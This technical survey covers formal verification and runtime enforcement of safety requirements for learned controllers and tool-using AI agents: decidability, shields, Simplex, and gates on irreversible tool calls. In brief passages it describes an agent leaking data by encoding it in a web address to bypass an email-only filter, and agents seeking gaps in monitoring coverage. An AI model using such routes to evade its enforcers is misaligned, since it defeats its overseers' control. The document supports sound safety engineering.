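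Checking the third condition means determining whether any state in the set leads to a next state outside it, which involves only one pass through the network. Branch and bound can do this if the plant is piecewise linear and linear inequalities describe the set. Once somebody has found the invariant, a proof for unlimited time therefore requires checking only one decision step. The undecidability theorem restricts the search for invariants, not this check, which works the same way whether an engineer guessed the invariant or another neural network produced it. A valid certificate proves that the policy is safe for that plant. If a month of searching finds no invariant, the policy may still be either unsafe or safe with an invariant that nobody has thought of.

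Wang and colleagues note that invariants are still hard to compute with many variables and general nonlinear plants, and that most existing tools go step by step for this reason.

Bastani and colleagues used a variant of the third condition on a simplified game of Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box and a paddle has to stop it from leaving through the bottom. They tried to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, instead of requiring every step to stay in the set. The ball can return only if the paddle does not miss it. The policy had a perfect score in 50 test games, but the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. They found two repairs, a new rule in the policy and a slightly longer paddle, and proved for each, in less than five seconds,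 that the repaired system never loses.

### Safety that survives small disturbances

Safety over unlimited time can become decidable if an assessor is willing to reject systems whose safety depends on exact measurements. A car like that would not be safe on a road. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (Bournez and Campagnolo, 2009) reviews several results of this kind. In Martin Fränzle's version, every step may land anywhere within a distance ε of where the loop would normally go. Fränzle calls a system robust if it is either unsafe, or still safe under disturbances of some size ε above zero. For robust systems whose states stay within a bounded region, a single algorithm can decide safety without knowing ε in advance.

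A grid shows why this is plausible. Suppose we divide the region into small cells, draw an arrow from one cell to another if some state in the first leads to a state in the second, and follow the arrows from the initial states. This search ends because there are finitely many cells. If it reaches no cell with a forbidden state, the cells it did reach form an invariant and the system is safe. If it does reach one, the path may not be real, because it can enter a cell at one point and leave from another. But such a jump is no longer than the width of a cell, so the path is a possible run of the system under disturbances of that size. If the system is safe under disturbances of size ε, a search on a grid with cells narrower than ε will prove it safe. The algorithm keeps halving the cells and, in between, searches for a real violation of the undisturbed system. One of the two searches must succeed,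 unless the system is safe but arbitrarily small disturbances can make it unsafe.

The undecidability proofs for bounded regions are consistent with this result because they use systems that store information in ever more digits, which a disturbance of any fixed size would erase. Eugene Asarin and Ahmed Bouajjani call a system robust if the states it can reach with no disturbance are exactly those that remain reachable as the disturbance shrinks towards zero. They proved that reachability is also decidable for systems that are robust in this sense, across several large classes of system.

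Other definitions of robustness do not make safety decidable:

- Thomas Henzinger and Jean-François Raskin allowed the size of the disturbance to vary from state to state. Their systems have an open transition relation, which means that if a step from x to y is possible, so are all steps from points near x to points near y. How near may depend on x and y, with no minimum above zero, and safety remains undecidable. Bournez and Campagnolo list the case with a fixed minimum as open in 2009.
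- Another definition applies to whole runs, and requires a system that accepts one run to accept all neighbouring runs. Henzinger and Raskin showed that the main undecidability results for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching survive this change as well.
- If the state can grow without limit, tolerance of disturbances does not help. Daniel Graça, Manuel Campagnolo and Jorge Buescu constructed differential equations that simulate a Turing machine correctly even when small errors affect both the equations and the starting point.

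The positive result should apply to the cruise control, because its speeds and gaps have natural limits and its sensors are noisy anyway. However, the computation required grows with the number of cells. With each variable cut into 1,000 intervals, three variables give a billion cells and twelve give 10³⁶. While the search is running, the assessor also can't tell whether the next grid will be fine enough or whether the policy has no margin.

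### Policies chosen because they are easy to check

A decision tree suits all of these methods better than a neural network does, because a tool can split a set of states exactly along the tree's boundaries, and the action in each piece is known. Bastani and colleagues used an algorithm called VIPER to train such trees to imitate neural networks, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm.

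Some of their trees lost no measurable performance. One with 769 nodes got a perfect score on the Atari version of Pong, matching the network it imitated. Verifying this tree took under three seconds per point, whereas Reluplex had taken up to an hour to answer the same question. On a harder task, making a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" run, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, a loss of about 4%.

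Their proof for a tree that balances a pole on a moving cart covered only the first ten steps and used a linear approximation of the physics. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) show that a policy can pass such a short check and still fail later. They selected six tree policies for the same kind of task, each with an average score of at least 490 out of 500. All six passed the check for ten steps, but the verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200, and for one it could confirm only 27. For two of the trees, they found actual runs that failed before step 200. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of a thousand runs would almost certainly miss the failure.

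König and colleagues' method, VESPA, uses failed proofs as training material. A verifier follows boxes of states through the loop until one touches a forbidden state. VESPA traces that box back several steps, to states from which the policy may still be able to recover, and retrains the tree, starting half of its practice runs from those states. The verifier then checks the new tree, and the cycle repeats.

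The results differ a lot between the two tasks. In the first, a car in a valley must build enough momentum to get over a hill within 200 steps. None of the 12 original policies was provably successful from every starting position. After at most five rounds of retraining, 53 of 60 runs produced a policy with a proof for all starting positions, and the average score rose from 84 to 92. The same procedure with ordinary starting states produced 46 such policies, so using the failed proofs helped, but most of the gain came from retraining and checking.

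On the pole-balancing task, retraining increased the average number of provably safe steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with at least 85.2 for retraining from ordinary states. The verifier did not prove any policy safe for all 200 steps, and it ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs. The average score fell from 496 to 423. König and colleagues suggest the score fell because practice runs ended at step 200 while scoring covered 500 steps, in which case their set-up caused the loss rather than the demand for a proof.

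Errors accumulate even with trees. In a single step, the boxes in the pole-balancing proofs were typically at most 0.02% wider than necessary. But if a box extends slightly past a boundary in the tree, the part past the boundary becomes an extra piece with a different action, and the verifier has to follow that piece from then on.

### Accepting only what a check can prove

All these methods are conservative in practice, so a company that relies on them will turn some safe policies away. Pérez-Acle gives the condition under which this is acceptable. His admission theorem concerns a check that either admits a program unchanged or refuses it. Let P be the set of all safe programs, O the set of programs that the check is obliged to admit, and A the set that it does admit. The check meets its obligations and admits nothing unsafe if

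O ⊆ A ⊆ P

A check that always answers can do this exactly when some decidable set A lies between O and P. This is because such a check is an algorithm that decides A, and any algorithm that decides a suitable A can serve as the check. If the check may never answer for some programs, a semi-decidable A is enough.

Suppose the payment agent writes small scripts to match invoices against orders. The company needs to allow scripts that read invoices, compare fields and add up amounts, and these make up O. The check could admit any script that uses only a short list of approved functions, none of which can send money or start another program. A reader can verify this from the script's text, so the admitted set A is decidable, and every script in it is safe. The company runs into undecidability only if it insists on admitting every safe script in an unrestricted language. O then equals P, so A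 must also equal P, which is undecidable.

Linux has used a check of this kind for years. Its eBPF mechanism lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a faulty program could crash the machine. Before a program may run, a verifier follows the possible paths through it and tracks the values that each variable could hold. The verifier rejects the program if it cannot establish that every memory access is within bounds, or if the analysis exceeds a fixed amount of work. Pérez-Acle classes the programs it accepts as a decidable set that leaves out some safe programs.

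Cruder checks leave out more safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on very small models of programs, where an exact answer is easy to compute. His simplest check admits a model only if no state contains the forbidden action. Of the 2,744 models with three states, 1,850 are safe, and the check admitted 71.9% of those. Of the 3,001,112 safe models with exactly five states, it admitted 47.3%. The share falls because the check rejects models even when the forbidden action is in a state the program never reaches, and larger models have more such states. For secrecy, the simplest check admits only models that never publish anything, and the share of compliant models it admitted fell from 35.3% to 10.9%.

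A better check loses much less. In another experiment, Pérez-Acle used methods that gave a verdict only when they had finite evidence for it. Tested on all 483,641 programs of one to four instructions in a simple language, the methods determined whether a program was safe in 98.2% of cases and made no mistakes.

These percentages do not estimate what a developer would lose in practice, because developers do not need every safe program. When the eBPF verifier rejects a safe program, the programmer can often add an explicit bounds check and submit it again. A developer whose policy fails verification can retrain it, as König and colleagues did. This requires extra training, and the accepted policy may perform worse. The loss in performance ranged from nothing for the car in the valley to about 15% of the score for the pole.

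## Which requirements can be enforced at runtime

A check before deployment has to cover everything a policy might ever do, so it rejects some safe policies. A runtime enforcer evaluates one proposed action at a time. For some requirements, this guarantees that any policy will comply, without interfering with policies that already do. For others, the enforcer lacks the information it needs or gets it too late. Most of the theory that separates these cases comes from computer security and concerns programs, but it also applies to learned policies because it assumes almost nothing about how a program chooses its actions.

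### From judging programs to checking actions

The boot-sector rule of Hamlen and colleagues is undecidable, but an enforcer that checks the address of each proposed write can guarantee that every program obeys it. The proof is by induction. Before the first step, nothing has written to the boot sector. Suppose this is still true after n steps. The next step either does not write to the boot sector or is a forbidden write, which the enforcer stops, so nothing has written to it after n + 1 steps either. The proof does not depend on what the program is designed to do, so it holds even if an attacker wrote the program or its behaviour depends on Goldbach's conjecture.

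For the same reason, the guarantee still holds after retraining. If the company retrains its payment agent overnight, or replaces it with another vendor's model, the enforcer still blocks every payment to an account that isn't on its approved list. A static proof about the old policy would not apply to the new one. The enforcer doesn't guarantee that the new agent will be useful, though, because the agent might propose only payments that the enforcer blocks.

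A program that obeys the rule runs just as it would without the enforcer, so this method rules out no safe programs. But Hamlen and colleagues note that monitoring usually slows a program down, and that it may detect a violation arbitrarily late in a run, when there is half-finished work to undo. A static check would have found the fault before the program started.

The induction also relies on assumptions that Schneider states about the enforcer's surroundings. Every relevant action must pass through the enforcer, the enforcer must be able to stop the program, and the program must be unable to alter the enforcer's rules or memory. The rules must also cover the right events. For example, a ban on sending messages works only if it covers every way of sending one, and Schneider warns that some may be hard to find.

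### Four conditions on a requirement

Schneider asked what an enforcer can guarantee if it knows only the run so far, and can only respond by stopping the program. He derived three conditions:

1. The requirement applies to each trace separately. There is then a test for single traces, called a detector, and a program complies exactly when the detector accepts all its traces.
2. If the detector rejects the beginning of a trace, it rejects every continuation. A program may stop at any moment, so an enforcer cannot let a bad beginning pass in the hope that later events will repair it.
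3. If the detector rejects a trace, it already rejects some finite beginning of that trace.

Any requirement that meets these conditions is a safety requirement, so an enforcer of this kind can guarantee only safety requirements. Several such enforcers can run together, each with its own requirement, and the system will meet all of them. This works because stopping a run early leaves the beginning of the same trace, which complies with a requirement if the whole trace would have.

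Schneider describes the enforcer as an automaton that changes state with each event and stops the program when it has no permitted transition. The rule "send nothing after reading a file" needs only two states, one before the first read and one after it. Other safety requirements need unlimited memory, such as requiring that a variable always equal the sum of its earlier values. Schneider expects requirements of practical interest to need little memory.

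Viswanathan added a fourth condition in 2000, which Schneider had left implicit: an algorithm must be able to decide whether the detector accepts any given finite trace. Hamlen and colleagues illustrate why this matters with the requirement that a program eventually halt. In their model, the enforcer can read the program's text, so the first event of every trace identifies the program. A detector could therefore reject every trace of a non-halting program from its first event onwards and meet Schneider's three conditions. No algorithm can compute this detector, so the fourth condition excludes it.

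The four conditions describe exactly the requirements whose violations are semi-decidable. Viswanathan proved this, and Hamlen and colleagues proved it for their own model. In one direction, an algorithm can apply the detector to every finite beginning of a program's traces, one after another, and will eventually find any violation. For the other direction, suppose an algorithm V eventually confirms every violating program. We can define a detector that, after n events, runs V on the program's text for n steps and rejects the trace if V has confirmed a violation by then. This detector is computable on any finite trace and eventually rejects every trace of a violating program.

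Every decidable requirement belongs to this class, because an algorithm that decides a requirement also confirms its violations. The class is larger than the set of decidable requirements, because it also includes the boot-sector rule, which is undecidable. An enforcer could run a static check on the program's text as soon as the program loads.

However, the class includes some requirements that an enforcer cannot guarantee, because the detector built from V might reject a program long after the program has done its damage. Hamlen and colleagues therefore conclude that the four conditions give only an upper bound on what an enforcer can guarantee.

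### Liveness and secrecy

A liveness requirement fails the third condition because no finite trace can show that it has been violated. In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service that the provider must then deliver. An enforcer can prevent the provider from doing anything else between payment and delivery, but it cannot make the provider deliver. If the provider stops, there is no action for the enforcer to block. Likewise, an enforcer that can only block payments cannot make the payment agent pay every approved invoice.

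Secrecy fails the first condition, because whether an offer reveals the company's price ceiling depends on what the agent would have offered under a different ceiling. Schneider points out that an enforcer can still guarantee a stricter requirement on single traces that implies secrecy. For example, it could block all messages to suppliers once the agent has read the ceiling, though this would also block many harmless ones.

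Hamlen and colleagues explain why the enforcer cannot, in general, rely on running a second copy of the agent with a different ceiling and comparing the two. Two runs can show an observer the same sequence of events at different speeds, so the enforcer might have to pause one copy indefinitely while waiting for the other to catch up. The comparison would become feasible if the agent had to produce each message within a fixed time and the secret had only a few possible values.

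### Violations that an enforcer recognises but cannot prevent

Some requirements meet all four conditions but still cannot be enforced at runtime, because a monitor can detect a violation without being able to prevent it.

An enforcer's own intervention may break the requirement. If an enforcer can only terminate programs, it cannot enforce the rule that no program may terminate, because even when it detects that a program is about to end, all it can do is end it. For the same reason, it cannot enforce the rule that every program must write a log entry before terminating. If the payment agent's company requires that no batch of linked payments ever remain half finished, an enforcer that blocks the third of five payments would itself cause a violation.

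Other violations result from events that no enforcer can block. Schneider's example is a limit, in seconds, on the wait for a shared resource. This is a safety requirement, but an enforcer cannot stop time from passing. A limit measured in execution steps instead would be enforceable, because the enforcer can stop the execution.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this observation into a general theory in 2012. They divide events into those an enforcer can prevent and those it can only observe, such as a clock tick or a hardware failure. Two of their rules show the difference:

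- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units. An enforcer can guarantee this by watching for failures, counting ticks and refusing logins.
- The system must deliver on every request within three time units, unless it stops. An enforcer cannot guarantee this. The trace is still acceptable after a request and three ticks, and the next tick, which the enforcer cannot prevent, makes it unacceptable.

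Basin and colleagues give three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a requirement to be enforceable. The empty trace must comply, an algorithm must be able to decide whether a finite trace is the beginning of a compliant one, and the enforcer must be able to prevent any event that would make compliance impossible. "Pay within thirty days" fails the third condition because the enforcer cannot stop the deadline from passing. An enforcer that could make payments itself could meet the deadline, but it would then be doing the agent's job.

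They also studied how hard it is to tell whether a rule is enforceable. For rules written as finite automata, the question is PSPACE-complete, and if the rule is enforceable, its automaton can serve as the basis for the enforcer. For rules written as pushdown automata, which also have an unlimited stack for memory, the question is undecidable, so people who write rules in a language this expressive have no algorithm that can check every rule for enforceability.

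### Violations recognised too late

Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time but cannot take it back or stop a program from using it. When a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. The requirement is that no program use the resource after announcing that it has finished, because two programs might otherwise use it at once.

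Two different detectors describe this requirement:

- The early detector rejects an announcement of release if the program could still use the resource in some continuation of the run.
- The late detector rejects a run when the program actually uses the resource after announcing its release.

Both define the same set of compliant programs, since a program has a run of one kind if and only if it has a run of the other. The late detector is easy to compute and meets all four conditions. But by the time it rejects a run, another program may already be using the resource, and the service can no longer separate them. The early detector would prevent this by suppressing the false announcement, but no algorithm can compute it.

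To distinguish such cases, Hamlen and colleagues define a benevolent detector. A detector is benevolent if there is an algorithm that always halts on finite traces and satisfies two conditions:

- If a program violates the requirement, the algorithm rejects every finite trace of that program that the detector rejects. It may reject some of the program's other traces as well.
- If a program complies, the algorithm rejects none of its traces.

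The late detector is benevolent because the algorithm only has to look for a use after a release. The early detector is not benevolent, because the algorithm would have to decide the halting problem. For example, a program could announce release, simulate a machine M on input w, and use the resource if the simulation ends. The algorithm would have to reject the announcement if M halts on w and accept it otherwise.

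The meaning of a claim that an enforcer guarantees a requirement therefore depends on which detector the claim refers to. One monitoring system was shown by its developers to enforce every requirement in the four-condition class. Hamlen and colleagues consider that result misleading because the system enforces some of those requirements only by signalling violations after they have happened.

### Undecidability returns when the enforcer must predict

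The boot-sector enforcer decides from the proposed write alone. The early detector's decision depends on what the program will do later, which is the original verification question asked partway through a run. The problem becomes undecidable again whenever the correct decision about one action depends on the policy's unlimited future behaviour. Looking ahead a limited number of steps does not cause undecidability. The enforcers of Hamlen and colleagues can simulate a program for any fixed number of steps, on every input it might read in that time.

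This problem is easy to overlook in agents that use tools. Suppose the payment agent asks permission to run a script. The request is a single action, but judging it requires predicting what an arbitrary script will do, and no algorithm can always do that correctly. A request for a password raises the same difficulty if the company cannot cancel the password afterwards, because the harm depends on what the agent does with it.

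The usual remedy is to move enforcement to the later action. If the script runs under the same enforcer as the agent, the enforcer can check each payment when the script attempts it, without having to predict what the script will do. In the resource example, the service could require every use to pass through the enforcer, which would block any use after a release. If the enforcer can't check the later action, it can apply a conservative check beforehand and allow only scripts that contain no means of sending money.

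An enforcer can also guard against everything a policy could do next instead of predicting what it will do. For the cruise control, the enforcer checks whether the brakes could still prevent a collision after the proposed action. The answer depends on the car and the road, not on what the policy does afterwards. Engineers use this check to define recoverable sets.

### Holding actions back

An enforcer that can do more than stop a program can guarantee more requirements. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) compares two kinds of enforcer by the same standard of soundness and transparency. An enforcer is sound if everything it lets through complies with the requirement, and transparent if it leaves compliant behaviour unchanged.

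Enforcers that can only stop the program are sound and transparent for exactly the safety requirements that an algorithm can check on finite traces and that the empty trace satisfies. If the empty trace violated the requirement, stopping the program before its first action would still violate it.

The other kind, which Ligatti and colleagues call an edit automaton, can also suppress actions and insert them later. It holds back the program's actions while the program continues as if they had taken effect, and carries them out once the sequence complies. Suppose a program that does anything at all must eventually perform an audit. This is a liveness requirement, but an edit automaton can enforce it by holding back every action until the program performs the audit. If the program never performs the audit, none of its actions take effect, and the resulting empty trace complies.

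This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal requirements, provided that an algorithm can check them on finite traces and the empty trace complies. An infinite trace complies with a renewal requirement exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. Renewal requirements include all safety requirements and any rule that a run must consist of complete, valid transactions.

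The class of requirements enforceable at runtime does not include the requirement that a program eventually close every file it opens, if there is more than one file. A program might open file 1, open file 2, close file 1, open file 3, close file 2, and continue this way forever. It eventually closes every file, but after the first step at least one file is always open. An enforcer that waited until all the files were closed would hold back the whole run, even though the program complies.

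### Rewriting the program

Hamlen and colleagues also consider rewriters, which change a program before it runs. A rewriter must always produce a compliant program, and if the original already complied, the new version must behave equivalently. Rewriters can enforce some secrecy requirements that an enforcer that watches only a single run cannot.

In one example, a directory contains a file whose existence must stay secret. A program complies if it behaves exactly as it would if the file were not there. No algorithm can decide which programs comply, or even confirm every violation. But a rewriter can enforce the requirement without deciding whether a program complies, by replacing each request for the directory's contents with one that leaves out the secret file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it.

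The company could protect its price ceiling in the same way, by removing it from everything the negotiating agent can read. What the agent tells suppliers then cannot depend on the ceiling. This only helps if the agent can do its job without knowing the ceiling.

Rewriting has limits of its own. Take the requirement that a program halt on at least one input, and count two programs as equivalent if they halt on the same inputs. Hamlen and colleagues prove that no rewriter can enforce this requirement, by using a supposed rewriter to decide whether an arbitrary program M meets it:

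1. Build a program M′ that reads a number i and an input x, runs M on x for i steps, halts if M has halted by then, and otherwise loops forever.
2. Apply the rewriter to M′. The result must halt on some input, so a search will eventually find one. Call it (j, y).
3. Run M on y for j steps. If it halts, M meets the requirement.
4. If it does not halt, M′ loops on (j, y) while the rewritten program halts. The rewriter has changed the program's behaviour, which it may do only if M′ violated the requirement. M′ therefore halts on no input, and neither does M.

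Whether M halts on any input is undecidable, so no such rewriter exists. Violations of the secret-file rule are harder to confirm than halting, yet a rewriter can enforce that rule. The difficulty of deciding a requirement is therefore a poor guide to whether a rewriter can enforce it.

### Gates in front of irreversible actions

Edit automata rely on being able to pretend that an action has happened, which Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge is often impossible. For example, an enforcer cannot wait to see what the program does with the reply to an email before deciding whether to send the email. Many tools that language-model agents use have the same problem, because the agent needs a real response from the outside world before it can continue.

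In *What Can Be Enforced?* (July 2026), Ray works out which requirements a runtime gate can enforce when actions are irreversible. The gate sees each proposed tool call and must allow, block or replace it before it takes effect. Once the gate allows an action, the action cannot be withdrawn.

An edit automaton can enforce the requirement that a confirmation eventually follow every payment by holding each payment back until its confirmation arrives. A gate must allow, block or replace the payment immediately. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that would have confirmed. If it allows the payment, the money is gone even if the agent never confirms. Replacing the payment doesn't help, because an equivalent payment raises the same problem and any other action changes the behaviour of a compliant agent.

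Ray's theorem covers every requirement that at least one trace satisfies. A gate can enforce such a requirement, without altering any compliant run, exactly when two conditions hold:

- It is a safety requirement.
- An algorithm can decide whether a finite history is still the beginning of a compliant trace. The algorithm may use the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about each action, which the theorem assumes are correct.

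If both conditions hold, the gate blocks any action after which compliance would be impossible. To see why only safety requirements qualify, suppose the requirement is not a safety requirement. Then some infinite trace x violates it, although every finite beginning of x is also the beginning of a compliant trace. Let a policy propose the actions of x one by one. At each step, the same history and proposed action also occur in some compliant run. The gate must not interfere with compliant runs, so it has to allow the action. It therefore allows all of x, which violates the requirement. Making random decisions doesn't help, because the gate would have to allow each of these actions with probability one.

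This argument needs a stricter definition of soundness than Ray's, under which a gate is sound if it never lets a history become impossible to repair. A gate that allows everything would meet Ray's definition for the confirmation rule, because a late confirmation is always possible. The theorem holds if soundness requires the whole trace to comply.

Letting a gate replace actions does not increase the range of requirements it can enforce, but it can make enforcement less disruptive. For example, a gate might reduce an excessive transfer to the permitted amount instead of blocking it. Ray's examples of enforceable rules include a daily limit on transfers to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked access. The daily limit needs a running total for each recipient and a clock that the agent cannot change. Another of Ray's rules forbids emailing personal data to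 unapproved recipients. To enforce it, the gate depends on a classifier to recognise personal data, and the theorem does not cover the classifier's mistakes.

The theorem also assumes that a blocked action has no effect. This is reasonable for an email, but a car keeps moving when an enforcer blocks its acceleration command, so an enforcer for a physical system always needs a safe action to substitute.

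### Does Rice's theorem make structural gates necessary?

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from undecidability. It argues for "structural governance", in which an AI agent's code can compute but cannot act. The code produces directives, which are data describing proposed actions, and a single boundary checks every directive and carries out those it accepts. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program's effects comply with a given rule. McCann infers that static analysis, runtime monitors and content filters all leave a gap that only this kind of architecture can close.

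The statement about arbitrary programs is correct, but the one about runtime monitors is false, at least on its natural reading. McCann writes that no monitor can determine in general whether a program's next action will violate a rule, unless it restricts the class of programs. The boot-sector enforcer determines this for every program, because it examines the action after the program has proposed it. The claim would be true of a monitor that had to predict the next action before the program had finished computing it, or judge the action by a test that no algorithm can carry out.

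McCann reserves "monitor" for a system that only observes, and calls a system that can block actions a "governance boundary." The proposed boundary is therefore an enforcer of the kind Schneider described. The objection that a monitor in McCann's sense can't stop anything doesn't depend on undecidability.

A narrower version of the inference is valid. Suppose a company accepts programs in an unrestricted language, wants a guarantee that none of them will pay an unapproved account, and refuses to reject any safe program. By Pérez-Acle's admission theorem, no check that either runs a program unchanged or rejects it can meet these requirements. The company must therefore rewrite the programs beforehand or intervene while they run, and a gate meets all the requirements.

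If the company gives up any of these demands, it has other options. It can restrict the language, as McCann acknowledges, or reject some safe programs, as the Linux kernel's verifier does. It can also require each program to come with a proof of safety that a computer can check. Pérez-Acle lists such proofs, kernel verifiers and runtime monitors as different, optional ways of avoiding the impossibility theorems. If the company uses one frozen policy and has a proof that the policy is safe, Rice's theorem gives no reason to add a gate.

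A gate does not guarantee every requirement either. McCann describes an agent that can query a database, send emails and browse the web, with a filter that checks only the emails. The agent leaks sensitive data by writing it into a web address and visiting that address. If every action had to pass through a single boundary, the boundary would inspect this request. But it would have to recognise disguised data in the address, and a check that the agent has permission to browse would let the request through. The boundary could block all browsing after a sensitive query, much like Schneider's rule against sending after reading, but this would also block harmless visits.

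Checks on directives are decidable only if the designers restrict themselves to decidable tests. McCann also argues that the properties of directives are "decidable by construction" because directives are structured data, but so is a program's text, and Rice's theorem shows that some questions about program texts are undecidable. If a directive includes a script for the boundary to run, whether the script will do harm is undecidable in general. A second paper, *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026), makes the restriction to decidable tests explicit and concedes that the decidability of such tests on finite data is trivial. Its substantial claim is that the programming language allows no effect without prior approval. The proof is an inspection of the language's rules, only one of which carries out an effect, and that rule requires prior approval. A deployed system has the same property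 only if its implementation also provides no way to bypass approval.

*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) likewise distinguishes routing effects through a boundary from judging whether an output or a rule is right, and claims a guarantee only for the routing.

*The Two Boundaries* contains a better argument for a single boundary, which does not depend on Rice's theorem. If monitoring covers 99% of an agent's actions and the gaps occur independently, the probability that at least one of 100 actions escapes monitoring is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The probability would be higher for an agent that looks for gaps. This is a reason to route every action through the enforcer, which Schneider's assumptions already require.

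### A checklist for a proposed requirement

Before relying on an enforcer, an assessor can put these questions to each requirement:

1. Can a single trace break it? If a violation only appears when we compare traces, look for a stricter rule on single traces, or keep the secret away from the policy.
2. Does every violation show in a finite trace? If not, the enforcer must be able to hold actions back until the trace complies, or someone must reword the requirement.
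3. Can an algorithm tell, from the history and the proposed action, whether compliance is still possible? If the answer depends on what the policy will do later, bring the later actions under the enforcer's control.
4. Which event makes a violation unavoidable, and can the enforcer prevent that event? If it is a clock tick or another driver's decision, the enforcer has to act sooner.
5. Does the enforcer always have a response that complies with this requirement and with all the others?
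6. Does every relevant action pass through the enforcer, and is the enforcer out of the policy's reach?

Suppose the company wants its agent to pay no supplier more than 10,000 euros a day and to report every payment above 5,000 euros to the auditor within an hour. The daily limit passes all the tests if the enforcer keeps its own totals, uses a trusted clock and controls every route to the bank. The reporting rule fails the fourth test because the violation occurs when the hour runs out.

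The company could instead forbid any payment above 5,000 euros until the auditor has received a report on it. The enforcer could then prevent violations by blocking payments. Unlike the old rule, this one delays large payments and stops any whose report never arrives. Whether that is acceptable depends on the company's suppliers.

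## Building an enforcer for a physical system

A car has momentum, so by the time its next action would cause a collision, every other action usually would too. Könighofer and colleagues note that many enforcers in the literature change a system's behaviour only when the trace is about to violate the requirement, which can be too late for a learning system that controls a machine. The enforcer therefore needs to test whether the car could still avoid a collision after the proposed action.

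### The recoverable set

When the enforcer blocks an action, a backup controller takes over, and what the car can still avoid depends on what that controller can do. It is usually much simpler than the policy. For a car, it may do nothing but brake. The recoverable set, R, consists of the states from which the backup controller can keep the plant safe from then on. The car in the first section that was too close to a stationary lorry to stop is outside R, even though it has not hit anything yet.

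Engineers build the enforcer in four steps:

1. They model the plant, including everything that other vehicles and the road might do.
2. They choose a backup controller and prove that it keeps the plant safe from some set of states.
3. They compute a set S that lies entirely inside R. This inner approximation is necessary because R itself is usually too complicated to compute.
4. In every control period, the enforcer predicts the next state under the policy's action. If every next state that the model allows is in S, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup controller acts instead.

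The proof that this works relies on two facts about R. Every state in R is safe, because no controller can keep a plant safe once it is already in a forbidden state. And if the backup controller acts in a state in R, the next state is also in R, because a controller that keeps the plant safe from now on also keeps it safe from the next step on. (This assumes that the backup's action depends only on the current state.)

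Suppose the plant starts in R and is still in R after k steps. If the enforcer allows the policy's action, the next state is in S and therefore in R. If it blocks the action, the backup acts, and the next state is again in R. By induction, the plant is in R after every step, so it never reaches a forbidden state.

Like the proof for the boot-sector rule, this proof uses no facts about the policy. The difficult proof is now about the backup controller, and engineers can choose a controller that is easy to verify. Making S smaller than necessary restricts the policy more than needed, but the guarantee fails if S extends even slightly beyond R.

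### Braking for an obstacle

Let v be a car's speed in metres per second and g its gap in metres to a stationary obstacle. The policy sets the acceleration every 0.1 seconds, anywhere from −6 to 3 metres per second squared. The backup controller brakes at 6 until the car stops, which takes v²/12 metres. The recoverable set is therefore

R = {(g, v) : g > v²/12}

This formula is simple enough for the enforcer to use R as S. A full period of braking reduces both g and v²/12 by 0.1v − 0.03, so their difference stays the same and the car remains in R.

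Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the policy proposes to accelerate at 3. During the next period the car would cover

20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 metres

and reach 20.3 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes 20.3²/12, or about 34.34 metres. The enforcer therefore allows the acceleration only if the gap is more than about 36.4 metres. Holding the speed steady requires 35.3 metres, and below 33.3 metres even immediate braking would be too late. A check that looked only for a collision in the next period would have allowed the car to accelerate with just over 2 metres to spare.

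Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4 metres per second squared. The enforcer still allows the car to accelerate at a gap of 36.4 metres, and one period later the car starts braking with about 34.34 metres left. It hits the obstacle at

√(20.3² − 2 × 4 × 34.34) ≈ 11.7 metres per second

or about 42 kilometres per hour. The enforcer followed its rule exactly and the induction is valid, but the model was wrong about the brakes. With the correct figure, the car would have needed a gap of about 53.5 metres. A designer who has to allow for wet roads must use that larger gap in dry weather too, unless the enforcer can measure the grip.

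The model also has to cover other road users. If the vehicle ahead is also travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared, it travels at least another 25 metres before stopping, so a gap of 8.3 metres is recoverable. That gap is too short if the vehicle ahead can hit a wall and stop almost at once.

### Four kinds of enforcer

Lui Sha's Simplex architecture follows the four steps most directly. Engineers compute S before deployment, and control passes entirely to the backup when the predicted state is outside S. The policy regains control only when the plant is well inside S or after a fixed time, to prevent rapid switching between the two.

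A shield computed from a finite model needs no separate backup controller. Könighofer and colleagues describe the computation as a game in which the enforcer chooses actions and the environment chooses how the plant responds. An algorithm starts with all the safe states and removes every state where, whichever action the enforcer chooses, the environment can force the plant into a forbidden or removed state. It repeats this until no such states remain. The remaining states form the largest set in which an enforcer can keep the plant, and the shield allows every action that is certain to keep the plant inside that set.

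For example, suppose a car on a track of cells can change its speed by at most one at each step, and then moves as many cells as its new speed. At speed 2, one cell from a wall, it can slow only to speed 1, so it hits the wall. The first round removes this state. At speed 3, three cells from the wall, the car's best move is to slow to speed 2, which leaves it one cell from the wall, in the state just removed, so the second round removes the speed-3 state too. At speed 3, four cells from the wall, the car can slow to 2, then 1, then 0 before reaching the wall.

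The rounded cruise control described earlier has 4.1 million combinations of speeds and gap. A shield could store which of eight accelerations are allowed for each combination in about 4 megabytes. Two more variables with 100 values each would increase this to about 41 gigabytes. A shield can instead work out which actions are allowed during operation, looking only a few steps ahead, but Könighofer and colleagues note that one such method has no guaranteed limit on its computing time. That method suits settings where the agent can safely wait for an answer.

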